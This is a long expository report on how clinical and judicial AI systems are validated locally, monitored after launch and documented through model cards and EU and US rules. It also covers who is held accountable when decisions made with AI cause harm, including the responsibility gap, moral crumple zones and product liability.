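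Overall, the AI did not improve the operators' biopsy recommendations. About 70% were correct before the operators saw its answer and 69% afterwards. They changed 11 recommendations, four for the better and seven for the worse.

Different equipment can have a similar effect. Li and Wang describe a model that examines thyroid cells on microscope slides. Its AUROC was 0.978 on images from a slide scanner and 0.895 on smartphone photographs of the same 100 slides. Varying the colours of the training images raised the smartphone AUROC to 0.960, so developers can prevent some of these losses if they know what equipment clinics will use.

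### A risk score in a new county

Courts have less evidence about how well their tools work in new settings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine sentencing tools in which the AUROC ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so some of the extreme results were probably due to chance. Very few validation studies reported calibration, even though a judge who sees a "high risk" rating needs to know how high that risk is.

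Suppose a county adopts a pretrial score from a state where 30% of released defendants in the top category missed a court date. The county texts everyone before each hearing, and only 15% of its top category miss one. The score may still rank defendants as accurately as before, but those in the top category are half as likely to miss a court date as judges think.

To find out, the county would calculate the score for several years of past defendants and compare the predicted rate of missed court dates in each category with the actual rate. It would first have to define a missed date the same way the state did. If the county counted only absences that led to an arrest warrant, its rate would look lower than the state's even if people behaved the same way. Because of the selective labels problem, the county could check the predictions only for people it had released.

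### What it takes to check each group

A system can work well on average and badly for a small group. Checking for this takes a lot of data, because only people who have the condition can show whether the software catches it. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d either way, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

true cases. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 cases. If 2% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs about 12,300 patients to find them.

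For a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, a study would need about 123,000 patients in total. Even with 246 cases from each of two groups, the difference in the system's sensitivity between them would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way.

False alarms are much easier to measure, because nearly every patient is free of the condition. About 140 patients without it are enough to estimate a specificity of 90% with the same 5-point margin. A hospital can therefore learn fairly quickly whether its software raises too many false alarms for one group, but may take years to learn whether it misses illness in that group.

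Even the large 2026 sepsis study had few cases in some groups. Its 227,091 visits included only 198 by Asian patients with sepsis, 30 of them at MetroHealth. With 30 cases, an estimated sensitivity of 60% could be off by about 18 points. Wong and colleagues found that the model's performance varied with each group's sepsis rate, but found no other major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity. This is good evidence against very large differences between the main groups, but weaker evidence about the smallest groups.

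A system can rank people well within every group and still be better calibrated for some groups than for others, so both ranking and calibration need to be checked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a tool that treats women like men may overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Such a tool could still rank the women correctly relative to one another.

Equal error rates aren't enough to show that a system works equally well for different groups, either. In the earlier example, the software had the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals. If the two columns described two groups at one hospital, 47% of the alarms would be right for one group and 14% for the other. Before the hospital can say whether the software has passed, it has to decide whether it wants equal error rates or alarms that are right equally often for both groups.

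### Who should do the testing, and when

Developers could validate a system broadly before releasing it. This is the cheapest option for small hospitals and courts because the developer does the work once, although it will presumably charge for it. American regulators often clear medical AI without strong evidence of this kind. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Some of the others may have passed tests on stored data from outside hospitals, which is a lower standard.

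Broad validation also can't provide all the information a hospital needs. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites for its second sepsis model, close to what independent researchers later found. But Michigan could not have learned from that figure that its cut-off should be less than half of Emory's.

That is the main argument for local validation, which both Patel and colleagues and Wong and colleagues recommend. Suppose a small hospital has 5,000 admissions a year and 2% of them involve sepsis. It will take two and a half years to collect 246 cases, but detecting a serious failure requires less precision. After six months the hospital will have 50 cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 11 points and easily distinguish it from the 33% of the first Epic model. It still won't be able to tell whether the software works equally well for every group.

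Staffing may be the larger obstacle. Someone has to extract the records, choose a definition of sepsis and do the analysis, and many small hospitals have nobody with the time or training. They could share the work without sharing patient data. The four health systems in the 2026 study ran the same analysis separately and compared only the results.

A small court would have to wait much longer than a hospital. If a county releases 400 defendants a year and 3% of them are arrested for a violent offence, the court will need about 20 years to collect 246 cases. For missed court dates, at a rate of 15%, it would need about four years. A state could combine its counties' data, but the combined figures might hide a county where the score works badly.

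Even a thorough local test eventually goes out of date, so some researchers emphasise continuous monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, notes that an unchanged model can behave differently when patients, devices, coding systems or clinical practice change. It lists discrimination, calibration, missing values and override rates among the things to monitor.

Some of these signals are much faster and cheaper to check than others. A small hospital might need six months to be confident that sensitivity had fallen from 80% to 60%, because it sees so few cases. But if a laboratory changes its computer system and blood counts stop reaching the software, the hospital could notice the missing values the same day. Small sites should probably start with checks for missing data. These checks can't detect every failure, since a model can receive complete data and still be wrong.

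There is little evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third simulations, and only one a guideline. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found 18 studies of what happens to clinical AI after development. Few followed systems in live use, and those that did were mostly in radiology and in rich countries.

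### When alerts change the outcomes they predict

A model can look less accurate when doctors act on its alerts and prevent the outcome it predicted. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 cases. In the records, only 30% of the alerts appear correct, although the model's predictions were as good as before. A model retrained on these records would underestimate the risk for such patients, much as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma.

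Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 study, patients counted as having sepsis only if their organ function had worsened and a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt the doctor to do both, and the records would then show a correct prediction even if the patient's organs were failing for some other reason. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed might never receive antibiotics, and so would not count as a case the software missed.

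Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but give two reasons to think the effect was limited. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the launch. The hospitals had also already been using alerts from the older model, so the switch probably changed doctors' behaviour less than a completely new system would have.

A hospital can avoid both distortions by first running the software silently, scoring patients without showing anyone the scores. This becomes difficult once staff rely on the alerts. Wong and colleagues could not test both sepsis models silently because the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

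A hospital could also get a clean comparison by hiding the score in a random share of cases, as the bail trials did, but it will struggle to justify this if it believes its alerts save lives. Outcomes for patients who score just below the cut-off are a partial substitute. These patients trigger no alert, so their outcomes still show whether the predicted risks in that range are accurate.

### Clinicians' part in monitoring

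The staff who use a system every day may notice problems that the statistics don't explain, but hospitals don't seem to give them much of a formal role. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Some hospitals may have had one that the studies didn't mention, since researchers often stop writing about a project once it is running.

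Published guidance has the same gap. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 publications on developing and evaluating decision-support software and found no suggestion in any of them to involve health professionals in monitoring after release. A hospital that followed this guidance could measure its CT software's accuracy every month and see it fall without asking its radiologists why. The radiologists might have noticed that the false alarms began with the new scanner.

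## What should be documented, and do overseers use it?

To confirm that the false alarms began with the new scanner, as the radiologists believe, the hospital needs to know when the scanner arrived, which version of the CT software was running each day, what the software reported for each scan and what the radiologist decided. It would also help to know whether the developer tested the software on that kind of scanner, but only the vendor's documents can show that, and the radiologists may never have seen them.

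| Reader | What they want to know | Where they might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, such as a hospital committee | Is the system likely to work here? | Model card, published studies |
| Overseer | Is this output reliable for this patient? | A line or two on the screen |
| Auditor or regulator | What happened, and did anyone act on it? | Technical documentation, logs |
| Person affected | Did AI play a part in this decision, and how can I challenge it? | Notice, explanation, public register |

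A 20-page validation report may be exactly what the buyer needs, but a doctor with two minutes per patient won't read it.

### The main forms

The standard documentation forms began with AI developers. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018 to record a dataset's purpose, contents and collection method, according to the overview in *AID-RT*, which presents a form for AI in radiotherapy. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, which describes the finished model. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* lists its nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors such as demographic groups, performance measures, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

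Medicine has adapted the card several times. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation made its first "Model Facts" label for a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch, according to the institute's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. A newer template, *SMART*, has seven sections. Its example card covers a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease. The card restricts the model to hospital outpatients aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis, so a doctor can see not to rely on the score for a 35-year-old.

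Researchers who publish studies of these systems have separate checklists. TRIPOD+AI (2024) has 27 items for studies that build or test a prediction model, including how researchers chose patients, defined the outcome and handled missing data. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials, such as the software version and how researchers handled poor-quality inputs. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies of AI in live clinical use. It is the most useful of these for oversight because it includes when and why users departed from the AI's recommendations. A study can meet every reporting requirement and still be weak. For example, a sepsis study can satisfy TRIPOD+AI with only 30 cases, provided it reports the number.

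In 2025 the international group STANDING Together published 29 recommendations on health datasets. Eighteen cover documentation, such as stating which groups are missing from the data, and the rest cover how developers use datasets. With such documentation, a hospital with many elderly patients could see before buying a model that it was trained on very few people over 80.

Some governments keep public registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. The United Kingdom's national standard for such records has fields for how a tool fits into a decision, who reviews its output, what training the reviewers receive and how people can appeal. A family could learn from such a register that a child-welfare office uses a risk score, but not what their own score was or whether the caseworker followed it.

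### What European law requires in writing

Three articles of the EU's AI Act require documentation for high-risk systems, on the same delayed timetable as Article 14.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation covers the system's design, training data, tests and known limitations, and the human oversight it needs. It is for regulators and the bodies that assess products, and a hospital has no general right to see it.

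Article 13 requires the provider to give the hospital instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could make it unsafe and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and explain how to collect and interpret the logs.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, the Act specifies what the log must contain, including who verified each match. For most other high-risk systems, it sets only general aims, such as helping to identify risks. A log for CT software could therefore record every output without recording what the radiologist did with it.

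Hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is too short for some of the most important checks. The small hospital in the earlier example would need two and a half years of sepsis cases to measure its software's sensitivity precisely, so it could never do this if it deleted its logs at the legal minimum. Privacy is a good reason not to keep detailed records indefinitely, but the hospital could keep de-identified scores and outcomes for longer.

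People affected by a decision get less information. The European Commission's *AI Act* acknowledges that when nobody can find out why an AI system made a decision, it is hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions, but this right, like the duty to notify them, covers only the uses in Annex III.

*The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

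### The American model card, adopted and then dropped

The United States had something close to a compulsory model card for less than two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies hospital medical records software. Certification is voluntary, but 96% of hospitals had a certified system in 2021, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025).

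From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the developer, the funding source, the intended use, uses to avoid, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools.

ONC has now removed both requirements. It proposed the change in December 2025 and adopted it in a final rule, HTI-5 (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

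ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC also argued that compliance discouraged investment and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Two years earlier, in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC had urged clinicians to tell their managers and vendors, "show me the source attributes!"

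Most public comments on the proposal opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards were mainly for a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an opinion piece by a company founder, makes the same argument. It adds that a standard form let hospitals compare vendors, and that each hospital now has to write its own questions for every tool.

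That is a good reply to ONC's argument, because the cards could have helped buyers even if clinicians rarely used them at the bedside. But it isn't evidence that they did, and there seem to be no published studies of how often purchasing committees read the cards or rejected a tool because of them.

The rule also allowed a vendor to comply without testing its model at any outside hospital. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software had to indicate when certain information was not available, including information about external validation and the schedule for updates. That disclosure would still be useful to a buyer, and having to make it might push a developer to do the test. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels, and a food label can change what a manufacturer sells even if few shoppers read it. Whether the American rule changed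 developers' behaviour is unknown.

Hospitals can still require the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system will probably get them, while a small one may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. The loss matters most for tools that the FDA doesn't review as medical devices, including many built into medical records.

### Documenting the oversight as well as the model

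The Dagstuhl framework includes a template for documenting details that even a perfect model card would leave out, such as who reads the alerts at night. Gaube and colleagues intend the template for developers, hospitals, auditors and regulators to fill in when they design an oversight arrangement or audit an existing one.

The template begins with the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. It then covers the real-time, systemic and compliance layers of oversight separately. The section on each layer covers the overseers' goals, tools, skills, authority and working conditions, and then how they monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

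Some of its fields are unusual. One covers harm that the oversight itself might cause, such as confusion over who should escalate a problem. Another covers ways the monitoring tools could fail, since a dashboard with delayed data can look reassuring while the AI is making mistakes. There is also a field for the overseers' intentions and priorities, the condition that Article 14 barely covers.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the organisation had formally designated two overseers. Documenting their roles and decision thresholds showed that each might leave a problem to the other, so the roles needed clearer definitions. An organisation chart would have made the process look safer than it was, because it would have shown two overseers without showing this risk.

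The trials are evidence that the template can be completed and can expose a gap on paper. Its developers ran the trials themselves and did not compare organisations that used it with organisations that didn't. They found that detailed answers required people who knew the work, the technology and AI governance. A small clinic may not have people with all of that knowledge.

### A sepsis alert, filled in

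The table below is a shortened version of the template's oversight part. The hospital in it is imaginary, but its cut-off of 14 is the one researchers used for Michigan in the 2026 sepsis study, where the model caught 60% of the cases they analysed.

| | Who watches what | When they intervene | What the hospital logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The patient's nurse sees each alert, and the doctor on duty makes the decision | The nurse examines the patient within 15 minutes; the doctor treats, orders tests or dismisses the alert | Score, cut-off, model version, missing inputs, times, names and action |
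| Systemic | An analyst checks missing blood counts daily and accuracy monthly; the sepsis lead reviews the results | Missing counts double in a day, or the model catches fewer than half of the last 100 sepsis cases | Results, decision, and any change to the cut-off |
| Compliance | A compliance officer checks that reviews take place and that the vendor announces updates | A review is more than a month late, or the software changes without notice | Dates, notices from the vendor, and who had to respond |

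Filling in even a short form requires some choices. The limit of half is set well below 60% because an estimate from 100 cases is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so a stricter limit would often trigger a review by chance. The form also names one doctor who makes the decision. If it listed only "the clinical team" as reviewing alerts, the nurse and the doctor could each assume that the other had dealt with an alert, as in the hiring case.

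An entry in the log might show that at 02:14 version 2.3 of the model gave a patient a score of 17, with no blood count available. The nurse examined the patient at 02:26, and at 02:40 the doctor dismissed the alert and selected "recent surgery" as the reason. If the patient developed sepsis at noon, a reviewer could see that the doctor had considered the alert and that the score was based on incomplete data. If the log contained only "alert dismissed", the reviewer couldn't tell whether the doctor had considered the alert or clicked it away by reflex.

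The hospital also has to record scores for patients who never triggered an alert, so that the analyst can calculate how many sepsis cases the model missed and what a lower cut-off would have done. Someone also has to add the eventual diagnosis. Without it, the analyst can count how often doctors disagreed with the model but can't tell whether the doctor or the model was right.

The same applies outside medicine. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that call workers in Allegheny County had seen with corrected ones. Without both sets of scores, they could not have shown that the workers resisted faulty ones. In Virginia, pretrial officers described informal changes that may leave no record, so a log that started with what the judge saw on screen would attribute the officers' decisions to the algorithm.

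Logs can also show how much difference human review makes. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, is piloting AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records of the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not.

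Those figures show that removing the review would have changed the answer for many patients. They don't show that the AI was wrong 22 times. It may have worked as intended by passing doubtful requests to a clinician, and the clinicians may have approved some treatments they shouldn't have. The public learned about this only because someone had kept the records and a lawsuit forced their release.

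### How complete published documentation is

Audits have found large gaps in documentation. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared Epic's documentation for 12 of its models with the items in 15 reporting guidelines. The median model's documentation covered 39% of the items that applied to it. The study predates the American rule.

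Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, searched for public information on 14 radiology products approved for sale in Europe. They scored each product on 55 questions about its development, testing and limitations. The scores ranged from 6% to 61%, with a median of 29%. Information about training data and limitations in use was often missing. Vendors may have given their customers more than they published, so the study is better evidence about what patients and outside researchers can find than about what hospitals know.

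Regulators' summaries have similar gaps. The Regulatory Review cites a 2025 analysis of FDA-cleared AI devices, which found that most of the public summaries lacked details of study design, sample size and patient demographics. In Europe, *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, an interview study, reports that clinicians lack relevant information from manufacturers and that model cards are not yet widely used.

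*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. Limitations and evaluation are the most useful sections for an overseer, and documentation in high-stakes fields may have the same gaps.

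### Whether documentation changes decisions

There is very little evidence on this. No published trial seems to have given a model card to randomly chosen clinicians, judges or caseworkers and measured whether they became better at telling the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones.

Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with more downloads. This suggests documentation can affect which model a developer chooses, but downloads don't measure whether developers make better choices or whether documentation affects decisions about patients.

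The closest clinical evidence comes from the trial of traffic-light warnings. Physicians in that trial also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy, but the traffic light alone may have produced the whole gain. Written instructions seemed to do little in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, where clinicians confirmed that they understood what a missing score meant but still missed needed treatments.

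Interviewees in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted information about a system inside the software whenever they used it, in terms such as false positives instead of developers' jargon. They thought clinicians might ignore even essential information if it was hard to find. That fits ONC's claim about unopened cards, but it could equally be a reason to improve the cards. Like the requests in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues, the interviews are evidence only of what people say they want.

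In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could randomly assign radiologists to use the CT software with no documentation, with a full model card, or with a single line that appeared only when relevant, such as "often misses thin bleeds along the skull". They would plant both missed thin bleeds and other kinds of errors in the software's results. Counting harmful overrides as well as detected errors would show whether the line made radiologists better at telling the software's errors from its correct results, or only more suspicious. Researchers should also check whether the warning made radiologists less likely to notice the other kinds of errors.

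### What the paperwork costs

ONC estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. That figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 certification requirements and revises seven others, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. It also includes developers' savings but not the time hospitals will spend asking vendors for the same information.

Most of the work of keeping a log falls on clinicians. Suppose the small hospital's model catches 60 of its 100 sepsis cases a year, and staff see about 30 alerts for each case caught, which is within the range in the 2026 study. If a doctor spent a minute explaining each of those 1,800 alerts, it would take 30 hours a year, which sounds manageable. The more serious problem is that requiring a form only for dismissals gives busy doctors a reason to order a test they don't think the patient needs.

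The hospital could record times, scores and actions automatically and ask for a written reason in a random tenth of cases, whether the doctor accepted the alert or dismissed it. This would take three hours a year and wouldn't penalise doctors for disagreeing with the alert. The hospital would still want a full review of the most serious cases, such as a dismissed alert followed by a death.

Cutting documents that nobody uses is reasonable, but whoever cuts them should first check with every intended reader. A hospital could cheaply find out what gets used by recording which pages of its AI documentation staff open and asking the purchasing committee which answers have ever changed its mind.

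### A model that its supplier keeps updating

Model cards work best for a fixed model with one purpose. A general-purpose language model can both summarise a patient's history and suggest a diagnosis, and its supplier may replace it after a few months. The supplier can describe the model's training and general abilities, but not how often the model omits an allergy from a particular hospital's discharge letters.

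A hospital, or the company that built the AI tool for it, has to document each specific use of the tool. For discharge letters, the record should include the exact model version, the standing instructions it receives, the records it can read, the tests it has passed and who checks the letters. A change to any of these can change the output. The log should also keep the text that the doctor saw, because the same request may produce a different letter the next day, and the old version may no longer exist when an auditor asks for it.

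Both the AI Act and the FDA allow developers to describe in advance the changes they plan and how they will test them, so that each change doesn't need a completely new assessment. This suits companies that control their own model, but is harder for those that build on another firm's language model, because they may not know what the next version will change.

A hospital's contract could also require the vendor to keep a version available for a set period, announce replacements, and allow time for testing. The Regulatory Review suggests making documentation machine-readable and giving each version its own record, so that a hospital's systems can check it continuously. This would make a version change easy to notice, but it wouldn't show whether the new version was safe for discharge letters.

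The hospital needs a fixed set of its own test cases for that. Suppose it has 300, and the old version gets 270 right. The new version corrects 12 of the old errors but makes 15 new ones, so it gets 267 right. Accuracy has barely moved, from 90% to 89%, and a model card that reported only the average would make the update look unimportant. But the overseers have spent months learning where the old version fails, and they have no experience of the 15 new errors. The most useful document for them would be a short description of those cases, which they should see before using the new version.

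## Who is accountable for a decision made with AI?

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The CT software reports no bleeding, the radiologist agrees, and a doctor gives a clot-dissolving drug. Both the software and the radiologist missed a thin bleed visible on the scan. The drug makes it worse, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. A good log would show who did what and when, but it wouldn't determine who is accountable for the harm.

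People use "accountable" to mean different things. Moral blame depends on whether someone acted wrongly and could have acted otherwise. Professional duty is what the medical profession requires of its members, and a licensing board can discipline a radiologist for reading scans carelessly even if no patient is harmed. Legal liability determines who pays the patient, and a hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong. Someone may also owe the patient an explanation of what happened and what part the software played, whether or not anyone is to blame or has to pay.

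### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can justly be blamed for what some machines do. On this account, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what it will do. An operator who uses the machine as described takes over control and responsibility, while the manufacturer answers for defects. If a machine keeps learning in use, neither of them can predict its behaviour, so neither has enough control to be responsible for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

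Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. If the program wrongly reports cancer in a healthy person, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer, who chose the less dangerous kind of error. In a footnote, he considers whether an expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismisses the idea because the program was meant for places without such an expert.

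Most hospitals and courts that use AI have an expert, and the law increasingly requires that person to check the output. This makes the expert formally accountable, but holding them accountable is fair only if they have the control that Matthias's argument requires.

The argument is also weaker for software that stays fixed after release. The manufacturer can't predict which bleeds the software will miss, but can measure how many, so it can foresee that some patients will be harmed.

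*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that there is no responsibility gap, because one could arise only if the AI were itself an agent that might deserve blame. Otherwise, the designer is responsible for how the AI performs, the hospital and physician share responsibility for using it, and the treating physician is responsible for acting on its output. Some harms will still be unforeseeable, but medicine already accepts such harms, such as unforeseeable allergic reactions to drugs.

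Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI leaves too many people responsible. The argument relies on strict moral answerability, a weaker idea than blame. People are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. Kiener's example is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but a driver who dismissed the death as bad luck and walked away would wrong the parents, who are entitled to an answer. That answer could be as short as "I did my best, but I failed".

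By this standard, the engineers who built the CT software, the people who tested it, the committee that bought it and the radiologist who used it could all owe the patient an answer. None of them has to explain how a neural network works inside. The standard seems right about explanations, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame, and a patient who gets an apology may still need money for years of care. When so many people are answerable, each can also blame the others.

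### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who control it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly showed how much cooling water was left, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made errors, but the designers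 had left out the gauge, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a pipe that kept clogging.

Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors later found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. This case fits the concept less well, because investigators found that the driver had been watching a video on a phone. Blaming the nearest person is a mistake only if that person lacked real control, which has to be established in each case.

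Overseers who have less control don't necessarily hold the AI or its developer more responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people monitored a simulated drone through ten critical situations. Decision support that restricted which actions participants could take didn't change how responsible they considered the AI or its developer.

### Green's case against oversight rules

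Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the law itself shifts blame for a system's failures from the officials who chose it and the vendors who sold it to the staff who work with it. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, and found that they ask people to catch errors that the evidence suggests people can't reliably catch. The policies also make faulty systems look safe enough to use.

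In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief called their work "sloppy". Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough. But the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it.

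Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show a judge a score that is not allowed to change any.

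Instead of relying on the overseer, Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it, in two stages:

1. The agency publishes a report explaining why an algorithm suits the decision at all. If people will oversee the algorithm, the report must include experiments showing that they can do so and that it improves their decisions.
2. The public or an elected body, such as a city council, reviews the report and can refuse permission.

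Some uses would be banned outright, because even perfect oversight can't fix an unjust system. If a tool violated families' rights, a caseworker who corrected its every error would only make the tool harder to argue against.

Green's claim about human ability now looks too broad. Call workers in Allegheny County resisted many faulty scores, and the judge in Dane County made better decisions than the risk score recommended. But nobody could have known this without studying each arrangement, which is what Green asks agencies to do first.

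The proposal has its own weaknesses. Experiments with volunteers may not show what tired staff will do a year later, so Green wants agencies to keep monitoring. A small county may be unable to run the experiments at all. A council vote could become another formality that officials cite when something goes wrong. A justification written before launch also doesn't compensate people harmed afterwards, since compensation is a matter for liability law.

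### What the patient has to prove

The patient with the missed bleed could sue the radiologist, the hospital or the software's manufacturer.

| Defendant | What the patient must show | What the two sides would probably dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The radiologist owed the patient care, fell below a reasonable standard and so caused the injury | Whether a careful colleague would have seen the bleed |
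| Hospital | It is responsible for a careless employee, or was careless itself | Whether it tested the software on its own scans and acted on reports of errors |
| Manufacturer, under EU product law | The software was defective and the defect caused the injury | How reliable people were entitled to expect the software to be |

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that malpractice law is broadly similar in the United States and Germany, but different people apply it. Courts in both countries compare the physician's conduct with what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, lay juries hear experts hired by each side. German judges usually appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

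Clinicians cannot defend a decision merely by showing that they agreed with the software. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts consider the clinician responsible for the final decision and regard the AI as a tool. The standard of care may also rise. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) propose the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated AI tool is established and accessible enough that the law can reasonably expect professionals to consider using it. After that, a radiologist could be negligent for working without the software.

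Causation can be harder to prove than carelessness, and the right comparison depends on the defendant. In a claim against the manufacturer, the court would ask what the radiologist would have done with software that worked. If the defendant were a hospital that bought untested software, the court might ask instead what the radiologist would have done without any. In the English screening experiment, the median reader caught 71% of the cancers the AI missed when reading without it, but 39% when reading with it, which gives a rough idea of how finely balanced the answer to the second question could be.

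Suppose a reader had exactly those rates and the AI never helped the reader catch such a cancer. Out of 100 such cancers, the reader would miss 61 with the AI, and would have caught 32 of those 61 (52%) without it. American civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so on these figures the patient would barely succeed.

In the United States, under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company that adequately warns the doctor usually has no duty to warn the patient. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that the doctrine works differently when AI advises a clinician than when it advises patients directly. If courts applied the doctrine to the CT software, the vendor might avoid a claim because its manual mentioned thin bleeds, even if the radiologist never opened the manual.

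### What changes in Europe in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Software that a hospital already uses will generally stay under the older rules. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the new directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, which removes an old doubt about whether software counts as a product.

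Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but three rules make this easier:

- If the patient has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results.
- If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
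- If the case is too technically complex to prove in the ordinary way, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the patient shows that it is likely.

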